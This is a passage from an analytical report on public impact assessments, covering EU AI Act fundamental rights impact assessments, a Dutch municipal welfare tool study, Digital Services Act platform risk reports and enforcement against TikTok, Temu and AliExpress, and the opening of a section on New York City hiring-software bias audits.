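The AI Act improves on the GDPR in one respect, because nearly every FRIA goes to the regulator whatever the deployer thinks of the risk. Under the GDPR, a controller can avoid showing its DPIA to the regulator by scoring the remaining risk a little lower. But Article 27 of the AI Act does not require the authority to read the form or approve the system, and the deployer does not have to wait for a reply. This makes it filing, the weakest kind of outside check on the scale in the first section, although an authority that does read the form has powers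 to investigate.

The penalty for ignoring the duty is also uncertain. In the version of the Act adopted in 2024, fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover apply to breaches of deployers' general duties under Article 26 but not to failure to carry out a FRIA, so penalties for that failure depend on national law.

Each member state also designates authorities that protect fundamental rights. These authorities can request data and documentation about high-risk systems when they need it for their work, and can ask the market surveillance authority to organise tests of a system. According to ENNHRI, the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions, at least 15 member states have given this role to their national human rights institution. Such an institution has more reason than a product regulator to examine how a late payment affects a family. But it will usually need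 somebody to point out the problem first, which is difficult if the people affected have neither taken part in the assessment nor seen it.

### How the duty weakened in drafting

The European Parliament's negotiating text of June 2023 contained a duty to involve representatives of the people affected, but much of that duty was dropped in negotiations with member states.

| | Parliament's text, June 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
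|---|---|---|
| Who must assess | Deployers of almost all listed high-risk systems | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of AI for credit or for life and health insurance |
| Affected people | Deployers involve representatives as far as possible and allow six weeks for replies; smaller companies are exempt | Deployers "could involve relevant stakeholders" (recital 96) |
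| Harms the deployer has no plan to mitigate | The deployer must not use the system and must inform the authority | No equivalent rule in Article 27 |
| Publication | Public authorities and the largest platform companies publish a summary, with any DPIA attached | Public authorities enter summaries of both in an EU database, with exceptions |

The change from "shall" to "could" removed the duty. Recitals explain a law and help courts interpret it, but they do not create obligations. Under Recital 96, deployers could collect information "where appropriate", particularly in the public sector, by involving stakeholders, including representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations, but they were already free to do so.

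Parliament's version was not especially strong either. It required the deployer to seek input from, for example, equality bodies, consumer protection agencies, employers' and workers' organisations, and data protection agencies. The deployer did not have to follow that input or explain why it had not. A cleaner with irregular pay would have depended on one of these bodies knowing about her problem. Still, an equality body with six weeks to read a draft might well have asked for the error rate among people with irregular earnings.

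By the earlier calculation, postponing the welfare office's software for those six weeks would also have needlessly delayed about 50 more households than using it would have. A well-organised office could avoid postponing the software by running the consultation while it negotiated the contract.

Consumer and human rights groups have criticised the result. *Towards a meaningful implementation of Article 27 under the AI Act* (2025), by the Spanish consumer federation CECU, objects to the duty's limited scope and "minimal procedural safeguards", and calls for active participation and more transparency. A system that needs a FRIA will often need a DPIA too, so most public bodies will still have the GDPR's qualified duty to consult. However, the surveys of DPIAs suggest that organisations seldom act on that duty.

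### What the public will be able to read

Under the Act, public authorities and those acting on their behalf must register their use of a high-risk system in a database run by the European Commission. They must provide their contact details, a link to the provider's entry, a summary of the FRIA's findings and, where there is one, a summary of the DPIA. The Act does not require anyone to publish a full FRIA. For DPIAs, the summary requirement is a step forward, because the GDPR lets public bodies withhold even a summary.

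Banks and insurers do not have to register as deployers. They send their FRIA to the regulator, and a customer who is refused a loan has no right under Article 27 to see any of it. The same applies to private providers of public services, such as housing companies, unless they act for a public authority.

Police, migration, asylum and border authorities register in a section of the database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. As deployers, they supply only their contact details and the link to the provider's entry, without summaries of the FRIA and DPIA. The market surveillance authority still receives the completed form, but the public does not learn what the assessment found and cannot tell from this database that the system exists.

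Some secrecy is reasonable here, since smugglers could use a list of the signs that a border system checks for. But the exclusion covers far more than that, including information that wouldn't help anyone cheat, such as how often software used to assess asylum applications is wrong for speakers of different languages. Canada's border agency, for comparison, has published the assessment of a facial recognition app.

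The usefulness of the public entries will depend largely on how honest their summaries are. The 2024 text sets no minimum content for these summaries. The welfare office could still write that its software reduces needless delays by 23% without mentioning the group that suffers more of them. The regulator could compare the summary with the full form, but the Act does not require it to.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, appears to leave these rules for deployers unchanged. The registration change explained in its recitals applies to systems that are used in a listed area but that their provider has judged not to pose a significant risk. Providers must still register these systems but now supply less information. They must also document their reasoning, which authorities can request. A system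 outside the high-risk category does not need an FRIA. If a vendor wrongly decides that its benefits software does not pose a significant risk, the office that buys it may never start an assessment, and outsiders have less information with which to challenge the vendor's decision.

### A later deadline and a draft template

The FRIA duty was originally due to apply from August 2026. The European Union's explanation of the amendments blames late technical standards and slow preparations by national authorities for a compliance burden "heavier than expected". This is a good reason to give providers more time to prove that their products meet unfinished standards, but a weaker reason to delay FRIAs. A welfare office can identify who will be affected if it withholds rent money without a technical standard, although it does need the provider's information about the system's accuracy and limits.

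The amendments also address duplication. Under the original wording, a FRIA was to "complement" an existing DPIA. A deployer may now refer to the relevant sections of its DPIA or copy them into the FRIA. This is sensible if the DPIA properly assesses the risks to people's rights, but nearly half of those that the European Data Protection Supervisor read did not. Copying from one of those would repeat its faults in the FRIA.

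On 16 November 2026 the Commission published a draft of the form that deployers will have to use. According to the European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, its AI Office wrote the draft with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. An explanatory notice gives guidance on who must carry out an assessment, when, and how this duty relates to the provider's obligations. Anyone can comment until 15 January 2027. The Commission also invited deployers to try the form on one of their own systems and plans to turn the final version into an online tool.

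The draft's questions follow the six parts of Article 27, which do not include consultation or publication. The finished form will therefore prompt deployers to consider either only if the Commission goes beyond the Article's list. The data protection regulators did so in their own draft DPIA template, which requires controllers who did not involve the people affected to explain why. A similar question would be easy to add to the FRIA form. It could not create a duty to consult, which the Act lacks, but it would at least show the market surveillance authority which deployers had not consulted anyone.

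The trials could also improve the form if the Commission asks people affected by the test systems whether the answers describe their situation. So far, only deployers have been invited. They can say whether a question is confusing or takes too long to answer, but they are poorly placed to notice a harm that the form leaves out.

### What the human rights institutions want

ENNHRI made ten recommendations to the Commission before the draft appeared. The most ambitious is that deployers should first ask whether they need AI at all. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, includes such "zero questions" in its method for assessing AI. They cover whether the system is the best solution, whether the organisation considered alternatives without automation, and what would happen if it did not use the system. The welfare office, for example, would have to consider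 rewording its income question before buying anything.

ENNHRI cites Rotterdam as evidence that such questions can stop a project. A Dutch rights assessment there concluded that the city should not use a fraud detection system. The assessors doubted that the system could be transparent enough or meet the legal requirements. Article 27 contains no rule that would have stopped the project, so a city less willing to follow the assessment could have recorded the same doubts and used the system anyway.

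ENNHRI bases its case for publication on the right to an effective remedy in Article 47 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. European courts have held that people need meaningful access to the relevant information to challenge a decision. Someone who has lost a benefit can hardly argue that the software's error rate was the reason if they have never heard of it. ENNHRI therefore wants the findings of FRIAs published in public registers as fully as possible, with narrow exceptions for trade secrets and national security. This argument is stronger than a general appeal to openness because it indicates what to publish. Applicants need to know what data the system used and how it tends to fail, but they do not need the source code.

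The network also wants deployers to involve affected people throughout the process, especially those who are poor or marginalised. It worries that organisations will save money by leaving FRIAs to their data protection officers, who know privacy well but may know little about discrimination or the right to a fair trial. It would like assessments to cover harms to society, such as damage to democratic debate, as well as harms to individuals and groups. Assessing harms to society is a poor fit for some deployers, such as a town that scores housing benefit forms and already has enough work determining who will be evicted.

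Researchers and campaigners have also written non-binding guidance. *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (Mantelero, 2024) traces the origins of the duty and proposes elements of a model template. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) and AI* (Mantelero, 2026), a later advice note for EU-funded researchers, treats participation as a separate topic. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, divides the work into five phases and is aimed mainly at public authorities.

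*Proposing PaFRIA* offers a participatory process designed around Article 27, so that a deployer could meet its legal duty and involve stakeholders in the same exercise. The researchers developed it over several rounds with deployers, experts and people affected by AI systems, and turned the six clusters of tensions they found into design principles.

Testing the process on all three groups was a good idea, because busy municipal staff will not keep using a method that only experts like. The work shows one way to run a participatory FRIA, but it does not compare the resulting decisions with those from an ordinary FRIA. Deployers who want to know whether the extra time is worthwhile will therefore have to rely on other evidence, such as the environmental cases described earlier.

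### Whether deployers are ready

The most useful evidence on readiness is *Assessing high-risk artificial intelligence*, published by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) in December 2025. FRA interviewed providers, deployers and AI experts in five countries, including Germany and Ireland, and held focus groups. According to a summary by the EU's asylum agency (EUAA, 2025), many people who work with high-risk systems do not know how to systematically assess or mitigate the risks to fundamental rights.

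Interviews cannot show how common this is across the EU. If anything, they probably understate the problem, because an organisation that agrees to discuss fundamental rights with a human rights agency is likely to take them more seriously than most. The finding also fits the weak treatment of rights in many DPIAs.

Deployers complain that the Act's requirements are costly and unclear, and part of the cost is real. A small town might have to pay a lawyer just to find out whether it needs a FRIA. But staff who don't know how to identify a risk to somebody's rights will not learn it from a shorter form. They need examples and someone to ask. ENNHRI similarly calls for practical guidance on what each right means and how AI might interfere with it, which it says would also give companies more legal certainty.

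The agency finished its interviews before the Commission proposed the 2026 amendments, so the study does not evaluate them. When the agency published the study, its director, Sirpa Rautio, said that simplification was welcome, "but not at the expense of fundamental rights".

### The Dutch assessment and the audit of 2024

The childcare benefits scandal gave Dutch officials a reason to start assessing algorithms' effects on fundamental rights early. The tax authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and demanded large repayments, and its software for selecting people for checks treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Later that year, the interior ministry published the Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA, or IAMA in Dutch), which researchers at Utrecht University had developed for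 it.

FRAIA is a long list of questions for discussion by a team that includes managers, lawyers and technical staff. The questions first cover why the organisation wants an algorithm, then the data and the algorithm itself, and then how staff will use the output. In the last part, the team identifies the rights at stake and considers how seriously the algorithm would interfere with them, whether it would achieve its aim, and whether a less intrusive method would be enough. FRAIA therefore covers necessity, which Article 27 omits.

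In 2022 the lower house of parliament passed a motion calling for such an assessment to be required before public bodies use algorithms to judge people or make decisions about them. No general legal duty followed. Participation in the national algorithm register, which the ministry opened that December, was also mainly voluntary. Like Canada's later AI register, it briefly describes each system.

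In 2024, 70 government organisations reported 433 AI systems, including experiments, to the Netherlands Court of Audit, which checks the central government's spending and performance. Only 5% of these systems, or about 20, were in the public register. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems they were using.

These figures need care because the organisations described their own systems, some of the 433 were never put into service, and others were internal tools that could hardly hurt anyone. The public loses little if a program that summarises meetings goes unregistered. Even so, 5% is very low for a country that other governments regarded as a leader, and an organisation that has not assessed a system's risks cannot know that the system is harmless. When registration is voluntary, officials are also more likely to register the systems they are comfortable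 describing. The AI Act should help by making registration compulsory for high-risk systems, at least outside policing and migration.

### A welfare tool seen from outside

De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) found in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* that outsiders may learn little from registration alone. They studied the register of an unnamed Dutch municipality, which covered 18 algorithmic systems in use and two retired ones.

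The researchers chose Avola, a high-risk tool that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola applies rules that people wrote to reproduce the benefits laws, rather than learning from data, and a caseworker makes the final decision. Such a tool may fall outside the AI Act, because a recital excludes systems that only execute rules defined by humans. The Dutch register and FRAIA also cover these tools, which can lead to people being wrongly refused benefits whether or not the Act applies.

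Eight people took part. Four worked for the municipality, two for municipal ombudsmen, who investigate residents' complaints, and two for civil society organisations, one of them ECNL. The study had five stages:

1. The researchers interviewed the municipal staff about the register and Avola.
2. They drew a first map of the system, showing the software, the people around it and the bodies that oversee it.
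3. The ombudsman and civil society staff discussed the register entry in a workshop and suggested changes.
4. In two further workshops of three hours each, one for municipal staff and one for the outsiders, six of the eight participants corrected and extended the map.
5. The researchers combined the six maps and used them to look for ways in which the arrangements could fail.

The last stage used a method from industrial safety. It starts with a loss that everyone wants to prevent, such as a wrongful refusal of benefits, then identifies the safeguards against it and the ways each could fail. In aviation, the safeguards might include a warning light and a pilot's training. Here they were the caseworker, the complaints procedure, the ombudsman and the courts.

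An ombudsman's researcher raised the possibility that an entry in a government database is out of date, which could start a chain of failures. Avola uses the entry and wrongly finds an applicant ineligible. The caseworker doesn't question the result because they believe Avola simply applies the law. A civil society participant noted that staff may also be short of time, and that quality controllers check whether departures from Avola's recommendation are justified, which makes it easier to agree. The applicant complains and the municipality deals with that one case, but unless someone collects the complaints and looks for a pattern, the next applicant has the same problem.

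The researchers did not observe this happening to anyone. The exercise was useful for the questions it raised, many of which the outsiders could not answer from the register entry. For instance, they could not tell how the municipality would handle a complaint, or whether the incident reports it sent to the developer concerned real people's cases or were just technical logs.

### "FRAIA: Yes; DPIA: Yes"

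The register entry contained particularly little information on impact assessments, only that the municipality had completed a FRAIA and a DPIA. The civil society participants wanted to know who had taken part in the assessments and when, whether the two had informed each other, and whether they still applied to the version of Avola then in use.

The answer can be "Yes" even if the team found a serious problem and did nothing, or never looked properly. A reader will probably take it to mean that experts looked for problems and found none, or fixed those they found. De Troya and colleagues warn that merely declaring an assessment can give the public a false sense of security. False reassurance may do some harm, since a journalist or councillor who would have investigated the system had it been listed as unassessed might move on to another.

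The municipality let the researchers read the FRAIA. They found no evidence that Avola violated anyone's fundamental rights, but some of the answers were poor. When asked which measures of error it used to evaluate the tool, the municipality had replied that errors happened but were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. If Avola were wrong in one case in 200 and caseworkers used it for 10,000 applications a year, 50 people would get a wrong recommendation. Those applicants would not consider the errors marginal, even if an official who hears about one a week might. The FRAIA also mentioned "legal tests" before launch without describing them, so an ombudsman could not use it to check whether Avola's rules matched the law.

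Outsiders could in principle have discovered this by requesting the FRAIA under the Dutch freedom of information law. The participants thought that journalists, academics and organisations like their own might do so, but that most residents would find it difficult. Someone who has just lost a benefit also cannot wait long for a document. A summary like the one the AI Act requires might not have revealed the problem either. "No violations found" would have accurately summarised this FRAIA's conclusions, but only a reader who saw the answer about errors would know how little evidence supported them.

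### Why the municipality did not involve residents

FRAIA is supposed to start a discussion that can include residents and civil society organisations, but de Troya and colleagues report that the municipality did not have the capacity to organise one. Based on an interview with an official who worked on algorithm governance, they also attribute the thin answers about errors to a lack of expertise or resources. Nothing suggests that the municipality was hiding anything, and it opened its internal documents to researchers who were likely to criticise them.

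For the study, a university team needed interviews, three workshops and a good deal of preparation to examine one tool with eight participants, none of whom took part as a benefits applicant. To do the same for all 18 systems in use, the municipality would need staff whose main job was to organise it. It could reasonably skip most of the low-risk systems, but it would still have to find people with the time to take part, and probably pay them.

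De Troya and colleagues suggest aiming the register more at ombudsmen, civil society organisations, journalists and independent researchers, who can understand technical information and act on behalf of the people affected. This is more realistic than expecting a tenant in arrears to study a rule engine. It also fits the 2024 finding by Rotterdam's auditors that it was unclear whom the city's register was meant to inform. The risk is that these groups are few and busy, and decide for themselves which complaints are important.

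The ombudsmen's staff were the least enthusiastic about the map. One of them said that the meeting between resident and caseworker was "the only human connection" on it. Another said that their work was more about how a person is affected than how a system works, and that the register gave only "the illusion of explanatory power". An ombudsman can learn from complaints what a wrongful refusal does to a family, but only from families who knew where to complain. The municipality could reach some of the others at little cost by asking a sample of refused applicants what had happened to them and reporting the answers beside the word "Yes".

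## Risk assessments by large online platforms under the EU Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in 2022, requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess the harm their services may do and publish a report on it. An independent firm must audit each service every year. The European Commission supervises the companies and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover. The AI Act's fundamental rights assessments, by comparison, involve no auditor, and the public will see at most a summary.

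The duties apply to services that at least 10% of the EU's population use each month. The Commission designates these services individually, as Peers explains in *Digital Services Act* (2026). The designated services include Facebook, TikTok, X, Booking.com, Pornhub and several Chinese marketplaces. In August 2026 the Commission added Reddit, the games platform Roblox and ChatGPT, which it classed as a search engine.

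### The yearly cycle

Article 34 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires each company to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" systemic risks from the design, operation or use of its service, including its algorithms. These risks include illegal content and damage to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children's well-being. The company must consider how its recommender system, the software that chooses what each user sees, affects these risks. For example, a video service would have to count the videos that promote starvation diets and also find out whether a 14-year-old who watches one diet video is then shown thirty more.

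Under Article 35, the company must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks it finds. The video service might limit how many diet videos it recommends in a row. It would also have to consider side effects, such as hiding videos by people recovering from anorexia.

Companies must repeat the assessment at least once a year, and before they launch any function likely to have a critical impact on the risks. Article 37 requires each company to pay for a yearly audit of its compliance with the Act. If the auditor recommends changes, the company has a month to adopt an implementation report that sets out what it will do, or why it will not follow the advice.

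Regulators receive each document as soon as it is ready, but Article 42 gives the company three months from receiving the audit report to publish them all together. According to European Commission guidance, publishing them together lets readers compare the company's account with the auditor's. The table shows the timetable for the first 19 services.

| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| The Commission designates the service | April 2023 |
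| The duties begin and the first assessment is due | August–September 2023 |
| The first audit report is due | 28 August–4 September 2024 |
| The first public reports are due | Three months after the audit report |

The first public reports were therefore due about 19 months after designation. On the same timetable, OpenAI would not have to publish a risk assessment of ChatGPT until about March 2028.

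Companies may remove confidential information from the public version, and anything that would weaken the service's security, undermine public security or harm users. The Commission wants them to black out such passages visibly, and they must give regulators a reason for each cut. The Commission may treat an unjustified redaction as a breach of the Act. Redaction is a better compromise here than usual because regulators have the full text and can judge whether each cut was necessary. However, the guidance also lets companies paraphrase confidential passages where absolutely necessary, and readers cannot see where they have done so.

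### Recital 90 and the people consulted

Under recital 90 of the Digital Services Act, companies should test their assumptions with the groups most affected by the risks. Where appropriate, they should involve representatives of users and affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations, for example through surveys, focus groups or round tables. This is firmer than recital 96 of the AI Act, under which deployers "could" involve such people. But neither recital creates a legal duty, and Article 34 of the Digital Services Act does not mention consultation.

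The Commission could still use recital 90 to interpret "diligently" in Article 34 and argue, for instance, that a company cannot diligently assess the risks to deaf users without consulting any of them. Such a breach would be harder to prove than a breach of an explicit duty to consult. Article 42 requires companies to publish information about their consultations, but only "where applicable", so a company that consulted nobody has nothing to publish and need not explain why.

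The companies say little about their consultations. ECNL's *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026) covers the 2023, 2024 and 2025 assessments of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. X named a few civil society organisations, but governments and law enforcement authorities dominated its list. Facebook mentioned subjects on which it had collected views, such as women's safety, but not the views themselves. TikTok said it had attended RightsCon, a digital rights conference, but not what it had learned there.

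Several companies also cited a forum on rights and risks organised by two industry-backed initiatives. The organisers published the recommendations that civil society groups made there, but ECNL found no explanation of how the companies had responded to them. Some companies may have listened carefully and written poor summaries, but neither readers nor the groups that took part can tell whether they did.

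Meta's risk assessments of Facebook and Instagram described closer relations with LGBT groups, which Meta had consulted about the effects of its policies on hate speech and harassment. In January 2025 Meta loosened its hateful conduct policy, and LGBT groups around the world condemned the change. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group's *Initial Analysis on the First Round of Risk Assessments Reports* (2025) questions how seriously Meta had taken the groups' advice and urges the Commission to investigate. Meta was free to disagree with the groups, but under Article 35 it must still show that its remaining measures deal with the risk.

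On 4 December 2026 the European Commission invited evidence for its evaluation of the Act (*Commission seeks feedback on Digital Services Act*). This gives campaigners who want a binding duty to consult an opportunity to ask for one.

### Three rounds of reports

According to *DSA risk assessment reports* (Albert, 2024), 19 of the 25 services then on the Commission's list published their assessments for the first time between 22 November and 4 December 2024. The other six were probably four pornography sites and the marketplaces Temu and Shein, which the Commission had designated later than the others.

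Most of these reports covered September 2022 to August 2023, so they were already more than a year old. According to the Commission's guidance, the Act required companies to publish the 2024 assessment, while publishing the 2023 one was optional. Many companies had therefore published the optional report but not the required one. Meta, AliExpress and Wikipedia published their latest assessments, while Booking.com, Zalando and Pinterest published both.

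The delay mattered in Romania, an example that EFF, an American digital rights group, uses to discuss the limits of these reports. In late November 2024 Călin Georgescu, an ultranationalist, unexpectedly won the first round of the presidential election, and local groups accused TikTok of amplifying his campaign. TikTok's newly published report contained an assessment from 2023, so it covered the company's general approach to elections but not this election.

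TikTok and X blacked out blocks of text in their reports. Most other companies appeared to publish theirs in full. Albert offers a generous explanation, that these companies preferred openness, and a cynical one, that their reports were too vague to contain anything worth hiding. The reports ranged from under 40 pages for LinkedIn to over 200 for Snapchat. Only Wikipedia published its assessment as a web page, so researchers had to extract the text of the others from PDFs.

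The next set appeared in November 2025. A third was still incomplete on 1 December 2026, when Scott and Jahangir described it in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*. Their publication had built a public library of the documents that people can search by asking an AI assistant questions.

Scott and Jahangir found that most companies now compare their protection of children with guidelines the Commission published in July 2025. Snapchat added the risk that criminals recruit children through its service. Google added the risks that people use AI while thinking about suicide or form unhealthy relationships with chatbots. Companies evidently change their assessments when a regulator tells them what it expects.

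X was less forthcoming about its own product in its report. The Commission is investigating whether X's chatbot, Grok, generated sexual images of people without their consent. X acknowledged that AI makes "synthetic intimate imagery" cheaper to produce, but mostly discussed images that people make elsewhere and post on X.

### What outside readers found

The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, whose members include the Center for Democracy & Technology and Access Now, read the first reports on Google Search, YouTube, Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. Its main criticism is that the companies neither examined nor dealt properly with the harm their platforms already cause and the damage they could have predicted (Kroet, 2025).

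Addictive design was one of its main examples. In its assessment, YouTube openly considered whether the service could cause behavioural addiction in children, and listed bedtime reminders and "Take a Break" notices among its safeguards. The group praised this, but found nothing in the assessment or the audit about how anyone had tested whether the reminders worked. The phrase "problematic use" appeared only once in Facebook's 95-page report. X warned that heavy use of social media might increase depression and self-harm, then cited its ban on posts that encourage suicide. The ban does little about heavy use, because heavy users may never see such posts.

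ECNL looked at more rounds and reached a similar conclusion. The later reports were better organised, and most now had a section on fundamental rights, but their content had hardly improved. TikTok rated its remaining risk to fundamental rights as "medium" without showing which rights were most affected or how it arrived at the rating. X sorted risks into three tiers without publishing the criteria.

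Where companies did give numbers, these often measured something narrower than the claim they were meant to support. X reported that users appealed about 2% of its "restricted reach" labels, which limit how widely a post spreads, and that it overturned 1% of those appeals. For every 100,000 labelled posts, that would mean 2,000 appeals and 20 reversals. X interpreted the reversal rate as about 99% accuracy, but it shows that X usually upholds its labels on appeal. It doesn't cover the 98,000 labels that nobody appealed, or harmful posts that X never labelled.

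TikTok received just over 3 million complaints in the first half of 2025 and reinstated about 1.3 million items, while reporting that its automated moderation was more than 98% accurate. YouTube received 483,750 complaints and reversed 247,357 decisions, or 51%. ECNL considers these error rates high and says the companies should have discussed them.

The TikTok figures are less contradictory than they look, because people mostly appeal decisions they think are wrong. If TikTok had removed 65 million items and made 1.3 million mistakes, all of which users appealed, its removals would have been 98% accurate even though 43% of appeals succeeded. That may be roughly what happened, or TikTok may have made many more mistakes that nobody appealed. An assessment of the risk to free expression should determine which is true, but this one did not address the question.

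The civil society network Liberties and the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD) compared the November 2025 reports with the earlier ones. Their paper covered seven services, including LinkedIn for the first time. According to Arning, who summarised the paper for Liberties, the two organisations could not find "any relevant progress".

All these reviewers are campaigners who had already told the companies what a good assessment should contain, and ECNL explicitly used its own recommendations as the standard. They also chose the services they considered most important for public debate, so their findings may not apply to Zalando or Wikipedia. But readers can easily check most of their criticisms against the published reports. The KGI, a research institute at Georgetown University, also found that the assessments and audits lacked consistent definitions and measures.

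National regulators, who meet as the European Board for Digital Services, are supposed to draw wider lessons in a yearly report on the most common risks. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Digital Services Act report lays out landscape of systemic risks online*, the first edition drew on the companies' documents, independent research and civil society contributions. *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures* (2026), an academic critique, calls the result largely a "descriptive compilation" and says readers cannot match claims to their sources. If so, a company's unsupported claim could reappear in a regulator's report and look better established than it is. The European Board for Digital Services (2026) published the second edition on 1 July, with an introductory section on the protection of minors.

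### Auditors chosen and paid by the platforms

Each company chooses its own auditor, within limits set by Article 37. The auditor's fee cannot depend on the result, and the auditor cannot sell the company other services related to the audited matters in the year before or the year after the audit. After ten consecutive years the company must find another auditor. But an auditor that hopes to keep a large client for ten years still has a reason to please it, as Selbst feared paid assessors would.

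An auditor can give a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative opinion. A negative opinion requires corrective measures and a new evaluation, according to *Doing Audits Right* (2025), a study of how sampling and legal analysis could be used in these audits.

Auditors sometimes find the platforms that pay them non-compliant. Scott and Jahangir report that in the 2026 round, FTI Consulting rated Pornhub as non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. Pornhub had again refused to verify the age of every visitor, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and endanger adults' privacy. FTI rejected the argument. The privacy concern is serious, and some digital rights groups share it, but the auditor had to judge whether the company's alternative protected children well enough.

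One auditor's firmness is not much evidence about how other auditors behave. This failure was also unusually easy to see, since a site either checks ages or doesn't. Pornhub kept its policy after the first negative rating, so the audit opinion alone was not enough to change it.

Auditors find it harder to judge how well a company has estimated a risk. The Act does not define how much addiction or disinformation is acceptable, so an auditor can fairly say that it has no standard against which to measure compliance. It is easier to check that the company has a procedure and follows it. YouTube could pass such a check by showing that it had introduced bedtime reminders, without showing that children went to bed earlier as a result.

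Auditors could use random samples to measure how accurately a platform moderates illegal content. Suppose an auditor drew 100,000 uploads at random, including some that the platform had already removed, and lawyers judged 500 of them illegal. If the platform had removed 400 of those 500, as well as 300 legal uploads, the auditor could report that the platform missed a fifth of the illegal uploads and that three in seven of its removals were wrong. TikTok's assessment gave only the number of items TikTok had removed proactively, which could rise because moderation had improved or because there was more illegal content.

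The Act allows auditors to leave parts of an audit unfinished if they explain why. In the first round, some gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating at the company concerned. This is understandable, because the Commission might soon contradict them with evidence they had never seen, but it leaves readers without an independent opinion on the most disputed questions. Auditors can see internal data that outsiders cannot, so they may be the only people besides the regulator who could have answered those questions. The Act also lets approved researchers request data from the companies, which could eventually make outsiders less dependent on the auditors.

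### TikTok Lite and the missing assessment

In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain. Its rewards programme gave users points for watching videos, liking them and inviting friends, which they could exchange for vouchers. Rewarding people for watching is obviously linked to addictive use, so Article 34 required TikTok to assess the programme's risks before the launch.

Within days of the launch, the Commission asked TikTok for its risk assessment of the rewards programme, but did not receive it by the deadline. On 22 April it opened formal proceedings and threatened to suspend the programme across the EU. TikTok suspended the rewards two days later. In August it committed to withdraw them permanently from the EU and not to launch another programme to get around the withdrawal. The Commission made these commitments binding and closed the case without a fine, though a breach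 could lead to one.

The case took 105 days, which is fast for its kind, partly because the Commission only had to show that a required document was missing, not that the rewards had made anyone addicted. TikTok could also give up a new programme in two countries without losing much. The public could not have raised the same concern, because companies do not have to publish assessments of new functions until the next yearly round.

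### Temu and the inadequate assessment

Temu, a Chinese-founded marketplace, had written a risk assessment, so the Commission had to show that the assessment was inadequate. BEUC, a federation of European consumer groups, filed complaints about Temu in May 2024, and the Commission opened proceedings that October. In February 2025 BEUC published test results showing that toys from Temu contained up to 240 times the legal limit of phthalates, chemicals linked to reproductive harm.

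On 28 May 2026 the European Commission fined Temu €200 million. *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists three faults in Temu's 2024 risk assessment. Temu relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own site, and it seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products. It also failed to properly examine how its recommender system and the influencers it paid to promote products could spread illegal products further.

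A careful reader might have spotted the first fault from the document alone. To establish the second, the Commission had an independent organisation buy products from the site. A very high percentage of the chargers failed basic safety tests, and a high percentage of the baby toys posed medium or high risks, such as parts that could come off and choke a child. Customs and product safety authorities supplied further data. The Commission's published list of evidence, which is incomplete, does not mention an audit, and Temu's first audit was not due until about a year after this assessment. None of the published reasons concerns a failure to consult.

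Temu called the fine disproportionate and said, in a statement quoted in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (Jahangir, 2026), that the decision concerned its first assessment and did not reflect its current systems. A first assessment deserves some allowance, particularly when the regulator has published little guidance. But Temu did not need guidance to test a sample of its own chargers, and BEUC had complained before the assessment was due.

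In October, the Commission accepted Temu's plan to correct the faults. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026) reports that Temu must now analyse the risks of its own platform, measure reliably whether its safeguards work, and examine its recommender systems. It has four months to produce an interim assessment covering the six months to 30 November 2026.

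A better assessment may not make products safer. On 17 November the Commission made a second, preliminary finding, about Temu's mitigation measures under Article 35. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* describes ineffective product checks, weak content moderation and an ineffective system of sanctions. Temu asks sellers for test reports on only a very small share of products and often does not check the reports, according to The Brussels Times' *Temu faces monumental fines as EU flags weak safeguards for unsafe products* (2026). Temu did not prioritise toys and electronics for physical checks, although it had itself identified them as high-risk. If the Commission confirms the finding, it can impose another fine.

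In July 2026 the Commission also fined AliExpress €550 million for failures in assessing and mitigating the risk of illegal products, the largest penalty under the Act so far. Ernicke reports in *Digital Services Act* that the company relied on a single measure that covered only part of its moderation, and so underestimated the number of illegal listings. ECNL made a similar complaint about X's 99% figure. AliExpress said it had invested substantially in risk assessment and called the fine disproportionate (Corder, *EU hits AliExpress with a record 550 million-euro fine*, 2026).

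Both fined companies sell physical goods, which a laboratory can test against existing safety rules. The Commission would find it much harder to show that a video service had underestimated the effect of its recommendations on teenagers' sleep, because it would need to know how the same teenagers would sleep with a different recommender system. The service could test this with an experiment, and the Commission could ask for the results.

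## Published bias audits of hiring software in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain hiring software to publish a yearly bias audit of it. A bias audit is narrower than an impact assessment, but there is evidence of how this publication duty has worked in practice. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) counted the employers that had published an audit, and the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, later examined how the city enforces the law.

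### Which tools count, and what employers must do

The law dates from December 2021. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) began enforcing it on 5 July 2023, after two rounds of public comment on its rules and two postponements. According to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), employers and employment agencies may not use an "automated employment decision tool" in the city without a bias audit and the required notices. The law applies to hiring and promotion.

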